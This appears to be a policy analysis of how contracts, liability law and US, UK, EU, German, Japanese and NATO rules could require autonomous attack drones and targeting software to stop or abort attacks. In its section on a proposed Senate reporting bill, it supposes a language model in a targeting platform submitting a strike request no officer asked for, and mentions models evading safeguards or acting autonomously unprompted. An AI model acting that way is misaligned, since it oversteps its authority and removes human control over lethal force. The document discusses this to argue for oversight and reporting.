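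The certificate in paragraph 2 exposes a dishonest supplier to liability under the False Claims Act. A firm that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A supplier that tested honestly would not be liable because a drone missed a stop, but it could be if a manager deleted failed flights from the report. The falsehood also has to matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials kept paying after learning that the drones had failed, the supplier would cite those payments as evidence that the falsehood didn't matter.

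Outsiders rarely see test data, so many such cases would depend on an engineer inside the company. The act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Law360's *Top Gov't Contracting Cases To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026* listed the constitutionality of these suits among the issues before the federal courts. If the courts ruled them unconstitutional, enforcement would depend on the Justice Department's willingness to bring the cases itself.

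Suspending the fleet is the quickest way to prevent another accident, and an army can ground drones it owns without asking anyone. The contract matters because it can settle who investigates, who pays for the repair, and whether licence fees continue while the drones are grounded. The GSA's February draft let the government suspend use until it was satisfied that the contractor had resolved performance problems. For weapons, the contract should also define the tests that end a suspension, so that a commander under pressure cannot simply declare the problem solved.

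### When government approval protects the supplier

Apart from whistleblowers' suits, only the government can use these remedies, and it may prefer not to. A person injured by a drone would normally have to sue the manufacturer under state law, and a precise specification can block that suit.

The rule comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the contract required a hatch that opened outward. The government cannot be sued for choosing a military design. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that judgments against contractors could threaten the same freedom of choice, and it shielded suppliers from liability for design defects under three conditions:

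1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The defence can end a case before trial. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a suit over the crash of an Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. The plaintiffs blamed the device that filters sand and dust from the air entering its engines. The Navy had approved the design, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal.

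The drone might hit a truck full of American soldiers during an exercise because the truck scored 0.91 as a match for the approved target. If the army's specification required the drone to continue at any score of 0.90 or above, the supplier could argue that the army chose the feature that caused the accident, just as the government chose the hatch in *Boyle*. If the army required only that the drone stop 95 of 100 invalid attacks, the case would look more like another example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity and leaves its construction to the maker. State law could still require that maker to include a safety feature. Suppliers are also generally not shielded from liability for stock models, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in April 2026, so a supplier has less protection if the army buys the drone off the shelf.

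This gives suppliers a reason to welcome detailed stopping conditions, but the government must actually review them. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court held that officials who accept a contractor's decisions without substantive review have not approved a design in the relevant sense. A supplier that drafted its own stopping conditions and got a quick signature might later find that the signature does not count as approval.

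A court could find it harder to decide whether the drone conformed to its specification than whether a hatch did. The specification allows five missed stops in 100, and the supplier could argue that the truck was one of the five. The soldiers' lawyers would answer that accepting an error rate is different from approving an attack on a truck full of Americans. It is unclear which side a court would favour.

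The duty to warn gives suppliers a reason to report failures, because a supplier that hid bad results from flights over snow could lose the defence. However, the duty covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. A supplier that never flew over snow has no such results to disclose, which is another reason for the contract to specify the tests.

The Supreme Court limited these protections in *Hencely v. Fluor*, the April case. An employee of Fluor, a military contractor, carried out a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan in 2016. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, sued the company for negligent supervision. The Court ruled 6–3 that the suit could proceed, because Fluor had allegedly acted against the military's instructions. A drone maker that skipped a required retest could therefore expect little protection from the fact that the accident happened in a war zone.

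The dissenting justices feared that such suits would interfere with the government's ability to wage war and expose sensitive combat documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). The concern about documents applies to stopping conditions, since a trial over the truck would have to examine the secret match score. A judge could restrict who sees the score, but that would also make it harder for the plaintiffs to prepare their case. Congress could still change the rule, for example by barring all suits over combat activities.

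A separate Supreme Court decision in February 2026 made it harder for contractors to end a lawsuit early. It concerned a related defence for contractors that follow government directives, usually called *Yearsley* after a 1940 case. If a trial judge rejects that defence, the contractor cannot appeal the ruling until the case ends (Manfredi, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable*, 2026).

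Contractors and injured service members see contractor liability differently. VFW (2026), a veterans' organisation, applauded the *Hencely* ruling for restoring a way to hold contractors accountable. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence firms would reconsider their risks and prices. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Covering the Contractors* (2017) sets out the industry's main economic argument, that suppliers who could lose such suits would buy insurance and pass its cost on to the government. The Court had accepted this argument in *Boyle*.

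They probably would, but the cost would differ between firms. A supplier whose drones rarely fail to stop on command should pay less for insurance and could offer a lower price, so liability would reward safety even if a careless tender left it out. Insurers would need reliable failure data to set those premiums, and there is little for a new weapon.

The soldiers in the truck have the most reason to worry. Under a doctrine from 1950, American service members generally cannot sue their government for injuries connected with their service. If *Boyle* also protects the supplier, they may be left with only military and veterans' benefits. Civilians injured abroad face other obstacles in American courts, even when no specification shields the supplier.

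If the army specified only results and left the design to the supplier, people harmed by a missed stop might keep their claims, but the army would have less say over the threshold, the reaction time and the other details that determine when the drone stops. It could instead keep the precise specification and fund compensation for those people without requiring them to prove that the supplier's design was defective.

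## What the United States requires of suppliers now

An American contracting officer who wants a stopping condition in a drone contract already works under rules from the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. Most of these rules are instructions to government officials and affect a supplier only when an official copies them into a contract or withholds approval for a weapon.

### Who must follow Directive 3000.09

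The Department of Defense addressed Directive 3000.09 to its own offices, the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies, not to contractors. A firm that builds a weapon contrary to the directive breaks no rule that applies to the firm itself, but officials may be unable to field the weapon.

The directive requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, on top of the usual tests and legal reviews. It does not ban them, as the Congressional Research Service points out, contrary to a number of news reports. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

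In the first review, which covers the design, the three officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will end an attack or consult its operator if it cannot complete the attack as intended, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that plans for testing exist. The second review covers results, such as tests under realistic conditions, clear procedures for switching functions off, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended. The second checklist does not repeat the item about ending an attack. The directive's general policy still requires tests of that function, but no senior official has to confirm before fielding that it works.

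This omission matters most for a drone that a firm developed with its own money. The directive requires both reviews when the department develops a weapon and then fields it, which suggests that a finished product needs only the one before fielding. Calling the drone a prototype would not avoid that review, because the directive defines fielding to include any release for operational use, however the department buys the drone.

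### Which weapons escape the senior review

Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends on how the department intends to use it. The examples below apply the directive's wording to typical products.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone sent to find any tank of a certain model | Yes | It selects its own target |
| Drone sent after one tank that an operator picked, with no autonomous mode | No | Semi-autonomous |
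| Interceptor defending a staffed base against a drone salvo, under supervision | No | Local defence against objects |
| The same interceptor guarding an uncrewed boat on deployment | No | Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | Outside the directive |
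| Software that proposes targets to staff | No | Outside the directive, unless the department considers it a weapon system |

The weapons in the first five rows must meet the directive's other requirements, including the one about ending an attack, but the last two products don't have to meet any of them.

Anduril's Altius drone could fall under different review rules without any change to its hardware. Just Security reports that the company has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, who watches and can intervene, but that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. If an operator does make that decision, the drone appears to be semi-autonomous and could skip the senior review, provided that the department did not also intend it to have an autonomous mode. If it attacked enemy vehicles on its own under an operator's supervision,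 it would need the review, because supervision exempts only certain defensive uses. Commanders need approval to make that switch, but it might take only a single software setting. A contract could enforce the rule by requiring that a drone approved only for operator-selected targets be unable to arm in any other mode.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. The design rules still apply under a waiver, so the weapon must still break off an engagement it cannot complete as intended, but the officials responsible for checking that it does so no longer have to.

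The directive treats software inconsistently. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them. If those functions run inside a missile launcher, the directive's testing rules apply. If they run on a staff officer's computer, as in Maven, the rules apply only if the department regards the software as part of a weapon system. Just Security adds that it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

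The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is deliberately vague. American officials have argued since at least 2016 that the right level differs between weapons and situations. Such vagueness is reasonable for a policy that covers weapons from torpedoes to drone swarms, but an engineer cannot test software against the word "appropriate". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the current version an inadequate response to the risks and found that it did not radically change the 2012 original.

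### The revision that Trump ordered

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, usually called NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, no revised version appears to be public, so suppliers still have to work with the January 2023 text. If the Pentagon has finished a revision without releasing it, Congress should know, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

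The White House said little about what the new text should contain. The revision has to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policies, which include both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update could radically change American policy on AI in war, and that the memorandum's policies would probably become contract requirements. Contracts are needed to bind companies because the memorandum instructs only agencies. Its order to end contracts with repeat offenders also covers firms that work only as subcontractors, so a model developer could lose both its own agreement with the Pentagon and its place in an integrator's product.

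Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He doubted that the Pentagon had analysed how a hurried revision might endanger American troops, and he asked what would offset the risks if the new text curtailed commanders' judgement. His six questions included how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support software, which the 2023 text does not cover, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on autonomous weapons, had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, but it is unclear whether he received any.

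Just Security's proposals for the revision are narrower and more useful to an engineer. In one example, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may search for and attack them individually. A stopping condition could settle this for a particular product, for instance by requiring the swarm to request new approval once fewer than half of the tanks are within a kilometre of each other.

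A new buyer may soon have to apply the revision, whatever it contains. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027. Officials are to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. A command that bought most of the military's drones could put the same stopping conditions in all its drone contracts, and few suppliers could ignore it. However, its stated mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly, which gives its buyers a reason to resist anything that adds months of testing.

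### The Senate's rules and the final defence bill

Congress can make rules that the Pentagon cannot rewrite on its own. In May and June 2026, five senators introduced bills on military AI, according to Just Security. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added a framework to its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, the annual law that authorises military spending and sets policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the framework largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee still supported military use of AI, and also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

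Under the committee's text, the systems it covers would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a means of intervention or termination
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The text would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

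The fail-safe requirement helps only while a drone has a working radio link. The supervision requirement is harder to interpret when a drone attacks a target that an operator approved before the link was lost. A human made the decision, but no one supervised the last part of the flight. A strict reading would prohibit such attacks, while a looser one would accept the approval as enough. The Pentagon would presumably prefer the looser reading, but a supplier would need to know which applied before designing the drone.

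Near misses are a valuable addition to the repository. If a drone turns away from a school bus with one second to spare, there is no accident to report, but the flight may reveal more about the recognition software than a hundred uneventful ones. Suppliers could learn from each other's near misses if they were allowed to read the repository.

The text may also cover software such as Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress was asking for some kind of governance over the decision-support systems that planned strikes in the war in Iran (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). He said planners now ask AI which weapons to use against a set of targets and have it build the plan of attack.

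It is unclear how much of this survived. Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December. In the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading in the titles on procurement or on research and testing matches the Senate's framework. That does not prove that the negotiators dropped it, because Congress often puts such rules in later titles. The previous year's act, for example, has the duty to report waivers of the directive in Section 1061 and the AI Futures Steering Committee, which ARI lists among its policy wins, in Section 1535.

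Two headings near the front of the final bill concern products that suppliers sell. Section 113 covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, and Section 226 covers "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. Either section would be a natural place for a stopping condition, but the headings don't show whether Congress included one. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature when the committee released it.

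### Reports from large AI contractors

In October 2026, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill that would put duties on companies themselves. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations imposing those duties. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions.

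Those companies would report on their security measures, on who has access to their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and on any theft or sabotage. They would also report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material.

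If a language model inside a targeting platform submitted a strike request that no officer had asked for, this bill would require the developer to tell the Pentagon, which could then look for the same fault in other products that use the model. The requirement might not cover a drone that attacked the wrong lorry because of poor image recognition, since the bill focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Its title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, suggests the same focus. Banks stresses insider threats and foreign theft, while Gillibrand talks about the lack of guardrails on powerful AI.

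The bill also needs to define what counts toward the $100 million threshold. The 2025 prototype agreements with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI would all exceed it if contract ceilings count, but might not if only obligated money counts. Palantir's main Maven contract exceeds it either way, although the bill's other conditions might exclude a company that mostly runs models from other developers. A small firm that sells recognition software to a drone maker for $5 million would not be covered, however many drones depended on its product. The reports would go to the Pentagon, and the proposal does not include publishing them.

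### Contracts that already shape a model's answers

The Pentagon already has standard contract wording about how a model should behave, though on a different subject. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour what he called ideological dogmas. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who runs the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent its buyers templates for carrying out the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three of them. The office that needs the model uses the first to choose what information to demand. The second tells bidders which documents to submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. Buyers must comply with the order, but they can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

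An official could produce three similar templates for stopping conditions without waiting for Congress. The first would be for selecting the entries that suit a product, and the second for requesting test results from bidders. The third would resemble the sample clause on notice, incidents and retesting.

One of Trump's principles requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which would be useful in targeting. If a model summarised an old record of a building for a targeting team, it should say that nothing recent confirmed the building's use. The platform could then block the strike order in response, but the principle requires only the warning.

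The guidance shows that the Pentagon is willing to specify a model's behaviour in a contract. It is much weaker evidence that the models then behave differently, because buyers rely heavily on documents from the contractor. According to one attachment, the amount of information will vary with the contractor's distance from the model's developer. A stopping condition is easier to enforce than a neutrality requirement, because inspectors can count how many times a drone turns away from the wrong vehicle, while two honest officials may disagree about whether an answer is neutral.

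### Why the state AI laws miss the weapons firms

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government on disclosure, with laws that require large developers of advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

Palantir, Anduril and Helsing probably fall outside all three state laws. California requires a framework only from developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York and Illinois laws are aimed at the same kind of company. Palantir and Anduril pass the revenue test on their defence income alone, but none of the three companies is known to have trained a model with that much computing. Palantir's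 platform can run models that other companies trained. The recognition software in a 12-kilogram drone has to fit on a small processor and does one job, so training it takes far less computing power.

The laws were written for developers like OpenAI and Google, but these companies' frameworks do not have to cover what their models do for the American armed forces. California's law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control, and it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about how its model behaves in a targeting system.

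State legislators could lower the computing threshold to cover weapons firms, but a state rule about how federal weapons behave would invite a legal challenge for interfering with military purchasing. These laws are more useful as a model for federal buyers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and a defence ministry could ask for the same audits of a supplier's list of stopping conditions.

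### The existing rules against a published standard

The table sets each part of a published stopping-condition standard beside the closest American rule or proposal.

| What the standard would do | Closest American rule or proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the supplier | Pentagon contract templates on "truth-seeking" AI | A template for stopping conditions |
| List the triggers | Directive 3000.09, for limits of time, area and other constraints | A list for each product |
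| State the response | Directive 3000.09: end the attack or consult the operator | Which of the two, and what the weapon does afterwards |
| Set thresholds and maximum delays | None | All the numbers |
| Require evidence | Directive 3000.09: realistic tests and, for some weapons, senior review | A pass mark, and a specific check of the stop before fielding |
| Require new tests after a change | Directive 3000.09, for critical safety features | A duty on the supplier, and any duty for software that is not a weapon |
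| Record and report failures | Senate committee text and the Banks–Gillibrand bill | Certainty that either becomes law |
| Cover decision-support software | Senate committee text, as Clark interprets it | A rule in force |
| Make the supplier publish its list | State laws, for the largest general-purpose models | Any application to weapons firms or lawful federal use |

The directive covers the most rows, so its pending revision would be the quickest way to fill several of the gaps. The Pentagon could require a stopping-condition list for every autonomous weapon and add the list to what the three officials verify before fielding. It could extend the requirement to targeting software without deciding whether such software is a weapon. But the directive now comes up for review every year, so a supplier could spend two years redesigning a drone to meet a new requirement and see that requirement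 dropped before the first delivery. A contract clause would better protect the supplier's investment.

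## What Britain, the EU, Germany, Japan and NATO require

America's allies also address most of their rules on military AI to their own officials. Britain has the most detailed text on what a system must do when something goes wrong. None of these allies appears to require suppliers to publish their stopping conditions. A drone maker would have to prove different things to each of them.

### Britain's directive and the missing contract terms

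The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive to everyone in the ministry who researches, buys or uses AI. It covers weapons and, unlike the American directive, software that recommends a course of action. Its central concept is the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed a system. For an attack drone, these might be daylight, open country and temperatures above freezing.

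Project teams must put bounds on a system's behaviour, which can be "geospatial, temporal, or functional". They must also define how the system will respond to inputs that it wasn't designed for but that they could reasonably expect, then demonstrate that response and show that it is safe. For example, if a drone that wasn't designed for snow might fly into it, the team must plan a response and test it. Where an enemy could push the system out of the conditions it was designed for, the team must consider whether it should "fail safe", perhaps by flying home, or "fail operational", by carrying on with whatever still works. The directive leaves that choice to the team.

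A fleet-level rule requires the ministry to withdraw a system in service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it withdrawn until the appropriate officials have reviewed it. The ministry must also safely halt development or deployment when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent.

These rules are closer to a stopping-condition standard than the American ones because they cover untested conditions, withdrawal from service and decision-support software. But they contain no thresholds or reaction times. If an application cannot meet a requirement, teams may also depart from it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

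The ministry must have as much confidence in AI from an outside supplier as in AI it develops itself. The project team must require the supplier to demonstrate its competence, which for a safety-related product includes providing evidence behind the safety case. A supplier that builds on someone else's software, such as an open-source recognition model, must explain convincingly why this does not undermine confidence in the result. However, under the directive, contract conditions only "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models over the product's life, so a team could comply with this wording and still sign a contract that gives it no right to inspect the model.

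In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked the Ministry of Defence for its view on placing transparency, testing and accountability requirements on private AI contracts. In a written answer, *Defence*, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) cited JSP 936, which requires external and in-house AI to meet the same standards. He added that the ministry would draw on Britain's market of independent assurance firms, but he did not mention any contract terms.

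CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that the directive's monitoring duties had not yet turned into "concrete contractual terms". The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property cover patents, designs and technical documents, and were not written for training data or model weights. Since April 2026 the ministry has had a fast-track process that aims to award AI contracts in three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average. A team with three months has little time to draft its own clause on stopping, so it will probably use whatever standard wording exists.

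CSIS proposes several additions to British contracts:

- standard rights over training data, model weights, test data and configuration files
- copies of these held by a neutral third party, in case the supplier fails or refuses access
- disclosure of other firms' models and components, at award and after any material change
- test evidence at each stage of a fast contract, in proportion to the risk
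- protected funding for monitoring and retraining
- agreed events that trigger a decision on retraining, with a named official to make it.

The last of these resembles a stopping condition. The events that trigger it include signs of falling performance and incident reports from operators, but the response is a decision about retraining, and the drone could stay in service while officials decide. A contract could instead suspend the affected function until they have decided.

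CSIS would also let routine updates, including retraining on fresh data from the same operating conditions, skip the full approval process. That would save time, but it could let through a fault like the one in the earlier example, where a drone retrained on winter images starts to mistake lorries for its target. If the approved conditions already included winter, that retraining might count as routine. JSP 936 offers some protection because it requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, and the faster route should keep those tests.

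Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that firms increasingly design military AI before the government asks for it, and so before anyone drafts a contract. *Written evidence from Professor Aurel Sari (DEF0002)* quotes Anduril's boast that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". JSP 936 advises such firms to get their own legal advice. Sari objects that only the government can determine what the law of armed conflict requires of Britain, and that small firms rarely have the expertise to work it out.

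He wants the ministry to set performance standards for particular uses, including how much human involvement each one needs, and thinks it can do so without new regulation. The ministry could add such standards to the revised JSP 936, which is in preparation. One standard for an attack drone could be the minimum share of invalid attacks that it must stop.

### What the EU exempts and what it refuses to fund

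The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that suppliers sell or customers use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act therefore does not cover recognition software that a firm sells only to armies. If the firm sells the same software to a police force, the police version falls under the Act's rules as they take effect, so the firm needs to be able to show what each version is for.

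Germany has made this a step in its purchasing process. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's concept for AI, tells project teams to decide as early as possible whether a system qualifies for the exemption and to record its purpose. The ministry defends the exemption by arguing that disclosure duties are not fully compatible with military secrecy and that paperwork could delay new capabilities. The secrecy argument applies more to disclosing exact thresholds than to disclosing general rules.

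The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint defence research and development, does not support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. It makes an exception for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Applicants must assess the ethics of their own projects, and the European Commission checks those assessments before it signs a grant.

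A supplier would have to show that a person can control both the choice of target and the decision to attack to get the money. But the rule requires only "the possibility" of control, so a drone with both a supervised and an autonomous mode might pass even if its eventual owner used only the autonomous one. The wording about strikes against humans is also open to dispute. A drone that attacks tanks kills their crews, but its maker can say that the target is the vehicle. A firm that develops its drone with private money never faces this check, even if an EU government later buys the drone.

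### Germany's orders for attack drones

The reported conditions on Germany's first strike-drone contracts are financial. The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved the purchases from Helsing and Stark in February 2026 but required new approval for orders above €1 billion per firm, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* describes a stricter arrangement, in which parliament must approve every new call-off order. The defence ministry must also report on future spending under the seven-year agreements, according to DroneXL.

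None of these accounts mentions a condition on human control. The contracts could still contain one that the public cannot see.

Shortly before the vote, IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist institute, complained that the ministry was buying the drones without the ethical criteria for their use that had been central to Germany's debate on armed drones in 2020 and 2021. It argued that by 2026 people were mostly debating whether the drones worked. One press report it cites says three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the Ukrainian front cut the link between Helsing's drones and their operators. The report was relevant to both debates and gave committee members good reason to ask what the drones did after losing that link.

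Germany could still refuse a drone that kept going when it should have stopped, if the armed forces included a lost link and a swapped target in the qualification tests. Calibre Defence reported that the armed forces had bought drones for testing from two German manufacturers in April 2025. STARK (2026) says that it will deliver several thousand drones within two years of successful qualification, and that earlier joint tests demonstrated the Virtus's performance, accuracy and reliability.

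In Deutscher Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a set of answers to members of parliament, the German government said that it influences the training of AI software through the terms it agrees with suppliers. When the members asked whether it demands source code from firms such as Helsing or Rheinmetall, it replied only that contracts for key technologies make provision for national security and technological sovereignty. The government also rejected fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and supported an international ban on them.

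How much that excludes depends on the definition. The ministry's concept defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is designed primarily to use lethal force only against people and that perceives, decides, acts and learns without any human influence or control. A drone built to find tanks would fall outside this definition, even if its operator could not intervene.

The concept also distinguishes human control from human interaction. A person should take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every attack requires it, and less involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea than in a city. If nobody interacts with a weapon after launch, control has to come from limits people set beforehand. On this reading, stopping conditions are a large part of human control over a drone that has lost its link.

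This is a change from Germany's earlier reassurance. According to a parliamentary question published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government took the view in 2009 that an operator could abort an attack by a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target, even after the attack had begun. The operator can do this only while in contact with the weapon. Janes reports that Rheinmetall's FV-014 can stay in the air for 70 minutes, long enough for a lot to change around a target.

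For AI in general, the concept calls for adequate tests with agreed error tolerances, and for regular audits once a system is in use. It also requires the ministry to make sure that AI it buys has been validated against NATO's principles for responsible use. These instructions to officials are useful, and they would affect a supplier once a tender stated the error tolerance as a number.

### Japan's guideline for development projects

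The Japanese defence ministry's guideline of June 2025 applies while engineers are still designing a system. Officials classify a project as high-risk or low-risk depending on whether the AI's output affects the equipment's destructive function. Software that picks out a missile's target would be high-risk, but software that predicts when an engine needs repair would be low-risk. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, which is meant to exclude lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. A technical review then covers matters such as human responsibility, operators' understanding of the system, bias, transparency, reliability and safety.

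This process would suit a stopping-condition standard because the guideline is public, so a firm can read it before joining a project, and the reviews take place early enough to change the design. At the technical review, officials could ask what the missile does if its target disappears, and require changes if the answer is unsatisfactory.

However, the criteria are general and apply to every high-risk project. They do not list triggers, responses and delays for a particular missile, and the guideline does not appear to require the contractor to publish the evidence it gives reviewers. Because the guideline covers research and development, the Japanese armed forces could also acquire a finished foreign drone by another route. Japan could fill much of the first gap by adding a list of stopping conditions to the technical review documents, but it would need a separate purchasing rule for finished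 products.

### How NATO standards reach a supplier

In a NATO standardization agreement, or STANAG, member states agree to use a common standard, for example for ammunition, radio messages or maps. Experts from the member states draft the agreement, and each government decides whether to ratify it and may register reservations. Governments that ratify it still have to put it into effect through their own regulations and purchases. A drone maker normally has to comply only when a contract or a national rule cites the standard.

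STANAG 4671, a NATO agreement on the airworthiness of fixed-wing military drones between 150 kilograms and 20 tonnes, already deals with a kind of stop. It calls for a strategy for handling a lost control link and a means of emergency recovery. The agreement is meant to protect other aircraft and people on the ground. It does not govern the choice of targets, and Helsing's 12-kilogram HX-2 is far too light to be covered. But it shows that NATO members can agree on a lost-link requirement and leave each manufacturer to design the response.

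No published NATO standardization agreement (STANAG) appears to cover stopping conditions for military AI. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to JSP 936. Germany's defence ministry intends to use a related NATO assessment toolkit if the alliance's trials of it succeed. Members of the Bundestag who questioned the German government in 2026 claimed that the board already sets binding standards. The government declined to confirm the claims in the introduction to their questions, and described NATO's principles only as guiding the allies' actions.

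NATO's principles include governability, which, like the Pentagon's version, covers switching off a misbehaving system. The German concept's summary of the principles lists the other five but omits governability. This may be an oversight, since the concept has a separate section on human control. But a supplier who relied on the summary would miss the principle most directly related to switching a system off.

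### Whether common criteria would change products everywhere

Allenhöfer's hope that several large buyers could move a whole industry depends on their asking for the same thing. At present a drone maker would find these requirements:

| Source of the rule | What the maker would have to show about stopping | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| British directive | Safe, tested behaviour outside the design conditions | When the ministry develops or buys AI |
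| EU AI Act | Nothing | Exclusively military products are exempt |
| European Defence Fund | That people can control target selection and attacks in strikes on humans | When a firm wants a grant |
| German AI concept | Validation against NATO's principles | When the ministry buys AI |
| Japanese guideline | Human involvement, reliability and safety | In the ministry's development projects |
| STANAG 4671 | A lost-link strategy | For larger drones, where a state applies the agreement |

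Germany's defence ministry (BMVg) wants NATO and the EU to share a framework for testing and validation, and would add national rules only where law or politics makes them unavoidable. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, because each is now working on similar questions alone.

The clearest gain would be in testing. If five countries each required 400 test flights, a supplier would have to make 2,000. If they accepted the same 400 and each added 50 for its own terrain and radios, the supplier would make 650. Firms would then have a reason to support a common standard, even if they disliked parts of it.

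Export sales are a harder test of the claim. Suppose an independent timer that disarms the warhead adds €500 to the cost of a drone, and a firm expects to sell 20,000 drones, half of them to buyers who don't require the timer. Leaving it out of those 10,000 would save €5 million. The firm would fit the timer to every drone if a second version cost €8 million to design, test and produce, but would probably make two versions if the second cost €2 million.

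A second version of the software costs very little to make, because one setting can switch the stop function off. The firm would have no reason to delete the function's code, but an export customer could ask for a version that ignores it. Common criteria would therefore spread the stop function to more systems than would use it. Buyers could ask the supplier to lock the setting, but a customer who wants to keep attacking under heavy jamming may then choose another firm.

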